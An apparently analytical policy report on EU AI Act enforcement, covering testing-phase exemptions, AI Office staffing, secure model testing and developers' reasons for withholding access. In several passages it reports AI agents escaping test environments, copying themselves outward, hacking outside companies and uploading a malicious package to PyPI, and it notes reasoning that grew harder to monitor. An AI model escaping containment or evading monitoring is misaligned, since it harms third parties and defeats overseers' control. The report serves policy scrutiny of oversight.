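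*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. It sorts such strategies by whether a company tries to stay outside the Act, fit within an exemption or end up in a category with lighter duties. Not selling a model in Europe is lawful avoidance. Calling a long commercial preview "research" while European businesses rely on it would come much closer to evasion.

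### The dispute over models that escaped during testing

When the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, lawyers objected that the models were still in testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews, "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", Bot Mutiny reported. He said that lawmakers had never foreseen agents escaping from tests, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

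Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reached a similar conclusion about the duty to report serious incidents. He thought Article 2(8) probably exempted OpenAI's case from this duty, although he considered it the most consequential AI security incident so far.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, answered the objection by saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack on it affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

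The comparison is a reasonable argument for having such a rule, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one. The exemption in Article 2(8) ends when a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, both deliberate acts. Whether a model affects the EU market is a different test. Scannell's reading fits the wording better, at least for a model that had no connection to anything on sale.

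The Commission may not need to win that argument. If the model that escaped came from the same pre-training run as a product already on the EU market, the Commission could say that the incident involved a model it already supervised. It could also examine how the companies protected their existing models and infrastructure. In its view, providers have to report serious cyber breaches related to a model or its infrastructure, including a model copying itself to an outside system.

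By signing the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic also committed to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Code includes development before release. A voluntary commitment can't extend the Act to conduct that Article 2(8) exempts. But a company that relies on the Code to prove its compliance would find it awkward to argue that it could ignore this commitment.

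The Commission is already asking about what happens before release. Constantin reported that Virkkunen told the scientific panel the first requests for information covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Nobody has publicly said that a company refused to answer on the ground that testing was exempt. If the Commission opens formal cases, companies will have a stronger reason to argue that it is, and a court may eventually have to decide.

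Even a complete victory for the Commission would change little about early access. It would establish only that the Act covers a model once it has escaped and caused trouble in the EU. Most unreleased models never do this, and the official said the Commission would not enforce the Act against those during testing. That is a concession, since the Commission's lawyers could have argued for more, but an anonymous remark to a journalist does not bind the Commission.

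### Claims that the Commission can evaluate models "before release"

When the Commission's powers took effect in August, The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reported that the Commission could demand to evaluate models "before regional release". It also said American laboratories faced two governments that each demanded a review before release.

This is wrong as a general description of the law. The Act does not require a company to get the Commission's approval before a launch or to wait for the Commission to test its model. The Commission has one of its weakest claims to access when a model is on sale in America but has not yet reached Europe, which is what "before regional release" suggests. The article also quoted Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, who said that a company with an American address is still within the EU regulator's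 reach. She was right, but a company's address does not affect whether its model is on the EU market.

The claim that the AI Act reaches a model before its release is closer to the truth if "release" means a launch to the general public. The Commission can probably order access to a model that European partners are already using in a preview, or that a company relies on internally to serve European customers. It also has a good case for access to a new version of a model already on sale. In each case, the public launch could still be months away.

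The power to order interim measures doesn't support the claim, because the Commission's own regulation of July 2026 can't extend the Act to models that the Act leaves out.

The AI Office could still prepare for an entirely new model, since it should know from the notification that the model is coming, often months ahead. By launch day, it could have consulted the AI Board, chosen experts and drafted a decision ordering access to investigate systemic risks. The Commission could then adopt the decision on the day the model went on sale and set a short deadline, so that testing began within days. Customers would already have the model, but the AI Office would avoid a three-month delay like the one ENISA had with Mythos 5.

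## Staff, expertise and secure handling at the AI Office

To start testing a model on launch day, the AI Office would need engineers, tests, computing power and a secure place to use the model, as well as a legal decision. The office has grown since 2024, but it has published no evaluation of a leading model, and many of its staff do work other than testing.

### What it takes to test a model

For a test like the UK AISI's simulated corporate network, engineers have to build the network, connect the model to the tools an attacker would use, and write software that passes commands and results between them. If they do this badly, the model may fail at tasks it could otherwise complete, and the testers will underestimate it. They also need to let the model use a lot of tokens. Testing one model on one network, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, can take a billion tokens.

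Testers who hold a model's weights need their own specialised processors, while those who use the developer's servers mainly need permission to send enough requests. Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe*, a list of proposals from the think tank CFG. That shortage affects training more than testing, since testing one model takes a small fraction of a large data centre. But the AI Office would still have to reserve secure machines in advance, and there is no public sign that it has done so.

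Testers also have to decide how to count tasks that a model refuses. OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra, as Martino Lena points out. Suppose a model completes 40 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 30. OpenAI's rule would give it 70%, while a tester who counted refusals as failures would give it 40%. OpenAI's rule is more cautious, but a regulator comparing two companies' results would need staff who notice when the companies have used different rules.

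Virkkunen said in October that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing required highly qualified specialists, experience and enough time, according to InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026).

### How many people the AI Office has

The Commission said around June 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave the figures in reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Agence Europe reported that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

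The office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had announced for its opening. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that it had only about 85 by December, of whom around 30 were implementing the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 people working on the rules within a year.

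Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from about September 2025, attributes the office's hiring problems to low pay, slow hiring and pressure to recruit from across the member states. Some staff had left for the UK AISI. The office had more than 125 employees by then, and two months later it was planning to hire another 53, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Those 53 were to help with new enforcement work and a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under official supervision, so not all of them would be hired to test advanced models.

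Reports from the summer of 2026 are harder to reconcile. On 31 July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported a total of 71 staff in the office's two main enforcement units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission had advertised contract posts in both units and expected about 40 more positions to open during 2027.

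The 38 people are probably the hires for these 40 or so positions, since the numbers nearly match. If so, most of the "new team" had not arrived when enforcement began in August. The 71 existing staff are a better measure of the office's staffing at that point. Just over 40 of them were in the safety unit, which would leave about 30 working on regulation and compliance.

| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
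|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | More than 140 | Staff planned for the opening in June | Law Society of Ireland |
| December 2024 | About 85 | All staff, about 30 of them implementing the Act | Voss |
| About September 2025 | More than 125 | All staff | Transformer |
| November 2025 | 53 | Planned extra staff, mainly for new duties | Bertuzzi |
| About June 2026 | More than 140 | All staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit | Agence Europe |
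| July 2026 | 38 | Additional people to monitor companies | McNeil |
| Summer 2026 | 71 | Staff in the two enforcement units | Politis |
| During 2027 | About 40 | Further positions expected in those units | Politis |

### Comparison with the British and American institutes

Total headcount is a poor basis for comparing the three bodies, because the AI Office's total includes lawyers, administrative assistants and people who promote AI in industry. Budgets are only slightly better. The UK AISI has £66 million a year and CAISI has $10 million. Transformer put the AI Office's starting budget at €46.5 million. The British institute started with £100 million, roughly two and a half times as much, for a narrower job, though the two sums may cover different periods and activities.

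CAISI had completed at least 40 evaluations by May 2026 on a small budget, with help from other agencies. Some may have been brief, and few of the results are public.

The UK AISI has published detailed results for several models, so other researchers can examine and criticise the methods it discloses. The AI Office has not published comparable work on a named model. Its staff may be very capable, but outsiders have no test results by which to judge them.

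### Whether the office has enough staff

Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Christoph, its report found that the AI Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for its enforcement work. If the Commission fills all roughly 40 new positions and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. That would still be almost 50 fewer than Pour Demain recommended, even if everyone in both units supervised models full-time.

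The AI Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, so officials may have to check whether a chatbot tells users they are talking to a machine. Christoph expected these extra duties to worsen the staff shortage. He also noted that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act had more people and years of experience in competition cases.

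The 160 figure is a useful warning about workload, but a poor measure of how well the office could test a model. Hiring 90 more lawyers would bring the two units to the target without improving the tests. A few dozen good engineers could probably evaluate the small number of new leading models each year, if they had the right equipment and didn't also have to write the legal decisions.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, some of the office's own officials worried that the office was understaffed and lacked the authority within the EU's hierarchy to respond to a major crisis, according to POLITICO reporting relayed by IAPP. The Commission's later statements mostly addressed the complaint about staff. Virkkunen gave Müller her staffing figures, and the Commission said the office had established the "structures and competencies" it needed to use its new powers.

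Hiring more staff would not resolve the complaint about authority, because the Commission would still have to adopt any urgent decision. The delay to the office's work in a crisis would depend on how quickly senior officials act, which has not been tested publicly.

CFG recommends paying government AI experts nearly as much as industry does. This would address one of the causes Transformer identified, though the office could still lose a good candidate through slow recruitment.

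### Outside experts and contractors

The AI Office has tried to make up for its small technical staff by buying expertise. Its tender for technical assistance on AI safety has a separate part for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission. Agents are particularly hard to test because they can act over many steps, and testers have to build an environment in which those actions have realistic effects.

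Another contract, probably from the same tender, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, will lead the consortium, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). It makes sense to contract out these subjects, since few officials will know both how a language model works and which steps in making a pathogen are difficult. The office still needs staff who can judge the quality of a contractor's tests.

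The Scientific Panel gives the office access to 60 independent experts. The panel has more members than the office's safety unit, but they are advisers, not employees. The office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, a computer science professor at Oxford. The European Commission says his role includes supporting model testing and evaluation.

Outside experts may be hard to find when the office needs them. Christoph thinks the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models is even thinner than the office's own staff. The Commission also has to check evaluators' independence and security procedures before it appoints them. A standing contract helps because the office can do most of this work before a dangerous model appears.

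ENISA can help the AI Office with cybersecurity. Agence Europe reported that it supports DG Connect, the AI Office's parent department, and that department's cybersecurity unit. By September ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so its staff were gaining experience that few other EU officials had. The AI Office could learn from them how to design realistic cyber tests. But ENISA got Mythos 5 for defensive use, and it is unclear whether Anthropic's terms would let it evaluate the model for a regulator or share all its findings.

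The office can also learn a good deal without testing a model. The Commission can interview company employees during investigations, McNeil reported, and the AI Office has a confidential channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who tells officials that a company stopped a test early could save them weeks of work. Such tips can't replace testing, but they can help a small team decide what to test.

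### Secure handling and the delay at ENISA

Testers who hold a model's weights have to stop anyone from copying them. When the developer runs the model, the weights stay on its servers, but someone who steals a tester's login could still use the model, perhaps with weaker safeguards than ordinary customers get. Testers also have to protect their results. If a model finds flaws in European hospitals' software, a list of those flaws would be very useful to criminals until the hospitals fix them.

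Testers must also keep the model away from real systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to do this in 2026. A European testing team with less experience should expect containment to be difficult too.

These risks help explain why Anthropic's offer to ENISA did not lead to immediate access. In early June, the two sides reportedly still had to agree on secure arrangements, and neither has published the terms or explained which points took time. The American export order accounts for less than a fifth of the wait. Much of the rest may be due to security talks, American control over Anthropic's choice of partners, or both.

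ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber by 10 September, so it could handle at least one such model. OpenAI's security requirements may have been easier to meet, or the agency may have prepared over the summer.

The AI Office could face similar problems with a model it ordered a company to provide. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, but the AI Office has not publicly described a comparable facility. The secure platform the Commission planned in July is for cyber defence. Until the office has a suitable facility, it may be safer to test the most dangerous models on the developer's systems.

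### Hungary's plan for teams inside the labs

In October, Hungary published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST), which would send EU experts to the developers. The experts could join while a company was still developing and testing a model, assess the risks, and slow or stop work on a model they considered dangerous, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*.

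Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, promoted the idea again on 1 December, when he arrived in Brussels for a meeting of EU ministers. He wanted concrete measures instead of more studies and ministerial declarations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just made similar proposals for involving independent experts in development and testing. Tanács argued that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough and that governments had to take up these ideas.

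The plan would solve part of the security problem, because the model could stay on the developer's machines. The experts could also use the developer's computing power and put questions to its engineers. But they would depend more on the company they were supposed to check, and the developer could learn the test questions from its logs unless the experts had a private way to run their tests.

FAST would also need many more staff. Putting four people in each of the five companies that have agreements with CAISI would take 20 people, about half of the AI Office's current safety unit. Most of those companies have their main laboratories in the United States, so the EU would have to persuade experts to move there or travel constantly.

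The power to stop development would be the biggest change. FAST would need either the developers' agreement or a new law, since the AI Act probably doesn't even let the Commission insist on testing a wholly new model before it goes on the market. An EU law might still be hard to apply to a laboratory in California that had not yet offered the model to anyone in Europe, and the American government might object.

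Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but doubts that more evaluators would be enough, because they would still judge companies largely by the companies' own standards. She cites GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. A FAST team could have measured how much harder, but that measurement would not have settled whether the loss was acceptable. She wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points in a model's development where companies decide such questions, so that they have to disclose and justify their decisions.

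## Whether fear of enforcement made developers withhold access

Developers have let the UK AISI test models before release since 2024, but no comparable test by the AI Office is publicly known. One explanation is that companies fear the Commission might use the results against them, which the law allows. It is harder to show that this fear influenced OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026, because neither company has said so and other explanations fit several of their decisions better.

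### How a test could lead to a fine

Suppose a company lets the AI Office test an unreleased model in March, and officials find a simple trick that gets past its safeguards against cyberattacks. The company partly fixes the weakness and launches the model in May. In the autumn, criminals use a version of the trick to attack a hospital, and the Commission opens a case. The March results would help the Commission show that the company knew about the weakness before the launch.

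If the company had gone to the UK AISI instead, the institute could have published an unfavourable report but could not have fined anyone. A cautious company might therefore leave the AI Office out, show it less, or wait until after the launch. It would be worried about enforcement exposure, the risk that a regulator will later bring a case against a developer using what the developer showed it.

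A weakness in a model is not in itself a breach of the AI Act. All models have weaknesses, and the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, not eliminate them. The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach, so a test result is useful to it mainly as evidence of what the provider knew and when.

The AI Office would get much of that evidence anyway. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have to send it a Model Report around launch, and the Commission can request further documents. So a voluntary test adds to a company's risk of enforcement mostly when it finds faults that the company had missed or had understated in its own report.

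Giving early access to the UK AISI instead of the AI Office also protects a company less than it seems to. The Commission can read whatever the UK AISI publishes, and once the model is on the EU market, the Commission can also ask the developer for the UK AISI's unpublished results.

### What the confidentiality rules protect

Article 78 of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces, requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. This covers trade secrets and source code, whether a company volunteered them or the Commission demanded them. The Commission must also protect the information against hackers and delete whatever it no longer needs for the original purpose.

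These duties limit who else can see the information, but they do not stop the Commission from using it. Article 78 lists the Act's "inspections, investigations or audits" among the things that confidentiality is supposed to protect. Recital 167, which explains the rule in the Act's preamble, gives its aim as trustful cooperation between authorities and contains no promise to companies that cooperate.

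If a company had agreed with the AI Office in writing that a test was purely for research, it could argue that the duty to delete required the office to erase the results afterwards and barred it from passing them to colleagues preparing a case. Without such an agreement, the Commission could reply that it had obtained the results to supervise the company, and that supervision includes fines. Deletion might not help the company much anyway, because officials would still remember which trick had worked and could formally request the company's own records of it.

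The European Commission's regulation of July 2026 adds more detailed rules, but they offer little protection here. Article 9(1) forbids the Commission to disclose business secrets obtained for proceedings it has already opened. A voluntary test months before any case does not seem to fall under that wording, so the company would have to rely on Article 78. Under Article 8(5), the article's limits on access to the Commission's file do not prevent the Commission from "disclosing and using information necessary to prove an infringement". Article 8(10) restricts the reuse of documents only by people who got them by reading the file, such as the accused company's lawyers.

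Under Article 9(2), those who voluntarily supply documents for a case agree that the Commission may give others access to them under Article 8. The purpose is to show evidence to the accused company, which may not be the company that supplied it. If Google volunteered documents about its safety tests to help the Commission in a case against OpenAI, OpenAI's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read them in full, under strict terms that forbid them to pass anything on to OpenAI. OpenAI itself might get a redacted copy of any that the Commission relied on. Google would have accepted that risk by volunteering the documents. It would not have agreed that the Commission could use them against Google, though nothing in the article forbids that.

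So neither Article 78 nor Articles 8 and 9 of the regulation prevent the results of a voluntary test from being used as evidence against the developer. The AI Office could offer that protection by promising before a test not to rely on the results in a fining case. No such promise is public, and it is unclear whether the Commission could bind itself to ignore a breach it knew about.

### What companies told the Commission

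Companies had a good chance to object in the spring of 2026, when the Commission consulted on a draft of the July regulation. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the proposed access to models "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". It wanted the Commission to order access only as a last resort. It also worried that source code would reach outsiders through the case file, and that an expert who tested models from several competitors might leak one company's secrets to another.

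BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, focused on access to model weights. It argued that the AI Office could do its job with API access or in a secure environment that the developer controlled. It added that if the EU could demand weights, countries with weaker security or hostile interests might demand them too. That concern might make a developer hesitate to give the AI Office access to a model even if the Commission had no power to impose fines.

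BSA came closest to raising enforcement exposure when it discussed logging. The draft allowed the Commission to have a company switch off its logs of the Commission's access. BSA objected that the company could not then check that the Commission had used its access only for the stated purpose. The worry is that officials might look for more than they said they would, though it concerns tests that the Commission orders.

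Neither association said that the threat of fines made its members less willing to show models voluntarily, or asked for a rule against using voluntary tests as evidence. Such a rule would be an obvious request if legal exposure were a major obstacle. But the consultation was about compelled access, so voluntary tests were somewhat off the subject. BSA also dated its reply 9 April, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and too early to reflect the argument about European access that followed.

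The Commission accepted some of the criticism. It raised the minimum time for answering preliminary findings from 14 to 21 days, let companies comment on the choice of experts, and limited its power over logs to what is necessary for an evaluation. It kept the power to ask for weights, so a company that disliked the draft because it wanted to protect its secrets would probably still dislike the final text.

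Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, Uuk (2026) complained in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the confidentiality rules were oriented towards protecting providers. He wanted the Commission to publish a redacted summary of each evaluation's findings, which would tell the public more but also make a bad result more damaging to the company. The fear he warned about was among small companies that build products on a developer's model, which could be afraid to come forward because they might lose access to it if they complained.

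In their statements, the developers do not mention enforcement as a reason for withholding a model. White reported that Anthropic's representative, Donny Greenberg, spoke of "additional geopolitical complexity" at the European Parliament's hearing in July and said that the company would keep working with the American government on a sustainable framework for customers and governments around the world.

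Discussing the UK institute in April 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told POLITICO that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic had not yet given the institute an unreleased model.

No developer has publicly confirmed that it withheld models because of possible fines. This is only modest evidence against the claim, since a company afraid of the Commission would have little to gain from telling it so, and lawyers would probably advise against it. But without such confirmation, the claim is a guess about developers' motives.

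### Reasons to cooperate

The rules also give companies reasons to be open with the AI Office. Christoph points out that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that signed the Code can expect "increased trust", while others can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. In the first year of the Act's rules on models, the office was to work closely with providers, especially signatories, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*.

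There are signs that the Commission kept its side of this bargain. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers received no formal request in August 2026 because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission. But nobody has said that any of these developers had let the Commission test a model, so this shows a benefit from talking, not necessarily from giving access.

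The Commission's power to order access should also encourage companies to volunteer it. A company that offers to let officials test a model can negotiate which version they use, where they use it and for how long. If it waits for an order, it may have to hand over the weights and switch off its logs.

This threat gives companies a good reason to cooperate over models already on the EU market. It gives them much less reason to share a wholly new model, because the Commission probably cannot order access before release. A company that shows the Commission such a model early exposes itself to enforcement and avoids little in return. The incentives are therefore weakest for pre-release access, the kind the British institute gets.

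In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered some damaging information to the Commission. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official, who said on 31 July that both companies had disclosed their models' attacks on outside organisations "bilaterally before they become public". Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported the same day that the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies. The Commission gained the power to fine them two days later.

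A company determined to give the regulator no evidence would not have told the Commission first. But both companies had promised in the Code to report serious incidents, and the news was about to come out anyway, so they had little to lose by doing so.

The AI Office then decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests, Bot Mutiny reported. By December, the Commission was reportedly preparing to open cases. There is no sign that it has used the volunteered documents as evidence. But company lawyers who could only speculate about the risk of enforcement in April can now point to an example. Fear of enforcement may therefore affect developers' decisions more in 2027 than it did in 2026.

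Anthropic has continued to publish unflattering facts since the Commission gained its powers. On 9 September it released a review of incidents in which four of its models had reached the open internet during tests. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, according to The Next Web. The Commission can use a public admission as easily as a test result, so Anthropic evidently does not hide everything that might count against it. But it chose the timing and wording of the review, which it could not do with a regulator's findings.

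### Other explanations

The most important alternative explanation is opposition from the American government. Schaefer reported in The Parliament Magazine in May 2026 that Washington had so far opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds (*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). In June the export order cut off all foreign users. The EU then raised the matter with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). If Washington made the final decision, Anthropic's opinion of the AI Act might not have affected the EU's access.

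In an opinion piece for CEPA, Ieva Ilves thinks that fear of fines influenced Anthropic, but that the company also kept Europe out because Washington no longer fully trusts its allies. In her view the two reasons support each other, since companies can cite European regulation and the American government can cite national security. This is her own interpretation, and she does not quote anyone at Anthropic. She suggests a restricted testing route within the Act, which would spare sensitive models from broad public disclosure. It would not protect the company from fines unless the Commission also promised that protection.

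Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, emphasised competence, telling Schaefer that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity" while the UK AISI had "a proven track record". *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025 the British institute had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had carried out no technical evaluations and had not yet appointed its Lead Scientific Adviser. The office still has not published a test of a leading model.

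If this explanation is correct, developers will not offer the AI Office models until it has a track record, which it needs models to build. The Office could build one without any developer's trust by testing models that anyone can buy or download, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and publishing the results.

Law also thought that Anthropic might be trying to limit "leak risk and bureaucratic drag". Leaks are a serious worry with a model that can find unknown flaws in software, but Anthropic shared Mythos with dozens of organisations, so one more careful user would have added little risk. Bureaucratic drag is more closely related to enforcement, though a company may dislike a regulator's forms and meetings without expecting a fine.

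A simpler explanation is that Anthropic released Mythos through Project Glasswing for the stated purpose of cyber defence, and the AI Office does not defend networks. This explains why ENISA was a more natural partner, but not why the UK AISI, which does not defend networks either, could test Mythos Preview in the spring.

Ilves and the law firm CMS both raised the possibility that Mythos was outside the Act while it was in a closed preview. A company that wanted to keep its model outside the Act would have a reason to avoid European customers, but less reason to avoid the AI Office, because letting a regulator test a model hardly looks like supplying it in the course of business. So the wish to stay off the EU market explains the shortage of early European partners better than it explains the lack of an official test.

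Developers may also favour the British and American institutes because testing with them could help to avoid binding rules. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, linked companies' enthusiasm for voluntary testing to efforts to prevent strict American and British rules. A company can hope that a successful test in London will make a binding law seem less urgent, but the EU already has such a law, so the same test there would not bring this benefit. On this account, the AI Office would get fewer models even if it never fined anyone.

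### How the explanations fit the cases

Four episodes from 2026 help distinguish between these explanations. In the table, "fits" means the explanation would have predicted the event, and "against" means it would have predicted something else.

| Explanation | OpenAI offers models to EU bodies, May | Anthropic offers Mythos to ENISA, May | Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.1 from the UK AISI, September | ENISA gets Mythos 5 after 2 August |
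|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement exposure | Against | Fits | Cannot explain it | Little bearing |
| American opposition | Fits | Slightly against | Fits well | Fits the delay |
| AI Office has no track record | Against | Fits weakly | Cannot explain it | Little bearing |
| Worry about leaks | Slightly against | Fits weakly | Fits weakly | Fits the delay |
| Release for cyber defence | Fits | Fits well | Little bearing | Fits |
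| Keeping a model outside the Act | Little bearing | Little bearing | Cannot explain it | Slightly against |

OpenAI is subject to the same law and maximum fine as Anthropic, and had signed the same Code. In May, less than three months before the Commission could start fining companies, OpenAI offered models to EU bodies and named the AI Office as a possible recipient. This is fairly strong evidence that the risk of enforcement does not generally stop developers from dealing with the regulator.

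OpenAI's offer is weaker evidence about early access because it did not include any unreleased models. OpenAI also had something to gain by looking more helpful than its rival. A company might accept some legal risk for that benefit while still withholding its unreleased models.

Washington treated the two companies differently. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June and that the new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI can reproduce known software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI was widening its partnerships in the EU while the export order prevented Anthropic from serving any foreign user. The two models had similar scores and faced the same European law, but only the one that Washington had restricted was unavailable in Europe.

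That comparison supports the American explanation for June, but less clearly for the months before, because the export order did not exist when OpenAI made its offer in May. Two models with similar scores on one test also may not be equally dangerous, and Axios mentions reports that a personality clash between Anthropic and the administration was behind the order.

Anthropic's offer of Mythos to ENISA is the strongest evidence that fear of enforcement made developers withhold access, because a company afraid of the regulator would have done the same. Anthropic had been talking to the AI Office about the model for weeks, and then offered it to ENISA, an agency that does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models.

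A company that simply wanted to help Europe defend itself would also have offered Mythos to ENISA. The agency's work suits the purpose of Glasswing, and members of the European Parliament had asked for ENISA by name. The offer therefore does little to show whether Anthropic feared enforcement. The evidence for that would be much stronger if the AI Office had formally asked to evaluate Mythos and Anthropic had refused while giving it to ENISA, but no such request or refusal is public.

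Giving access to ENISA also doesn't fully protect a developer from enforcement. ENISA supports the Commission department to which the AI Office belongs, and nothing in Article 78 or the July regulation clearly prevents the Commission from using what ENISA tells it. Anthropic may have addressed this in its terms for the agency, which are secret. If those terms forbid ENISA to share its findings with the AI Office, that would considerably strengthen the case that fear of enforcement made developers withhold access.

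ENISA got Mythos 5 about a month after the Commission gained its power to fine on 2 August. If enforcement had been Anthropic's main concern, it might have let the offer lapse over the summer. But ENISA cannot fine Anthropic under the Act, so the timing is weak evidence of how the company would have treated the AI Office.

Anthropic made its offer at the end of May, before the new powers took effect, which counts against the simple explanation that the powers frightened it into cooperating. The prospect of compelled access could have encouraged the offer or sped up the talks, but the American order and the need for secure arrangements explain at least part of the delay. The Next Web noted that the Commission has not said whether its pressure made any difference.

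**Mythos 5.1 and the UK AISI.** Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before launch. The risk of enforcement cannot explain this, because the institute cannot fine anyone. Nor can a poor track record, because it had tested more leading models than almost any other public body. American policy can explain it, especially as the White House was later reported to have asked developers to give its own officials access first. This is the strongest evidence from any of the four cases, though it rests on press reports and Anthropic has never given its reasons.

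The Next Web reported that the lawyer Preston Byrne suggested Britain might get American software earlier if it regulated online speech less heavily. If so, a country could lose access because Americans resent its laws in general, even if its testers have no part in enforcing them. The EU would be at least as exposed to such resentment, but the resentment has little to do with how test results are used.

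The case shows that developers sometimes withhold models for reasons other than fines. Fines may still play a part in Europe, where American pressure and the risk of enforcement could both influence developers. But the AI Office's lack of early access is not by itself evidence that developers fear enforcement, because a body with no power to fine has also gone without early access.

Developers' relations with their own government also count against the idea that they avoid any authority able to harm them. The June export order led Anthropic to disable its two best models for every customer, and few fines could do that much harm so quickly. Yet less than three months later, American organisations reportedly had Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic could hardly refuse its own government, but it can launch a model elsewhere before releasing it in Europe. A government that can punish a company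 may get early access if the company has no real option to refuse, and the AI Office does not yet have that kind of power over a model that has never been on the EU market.
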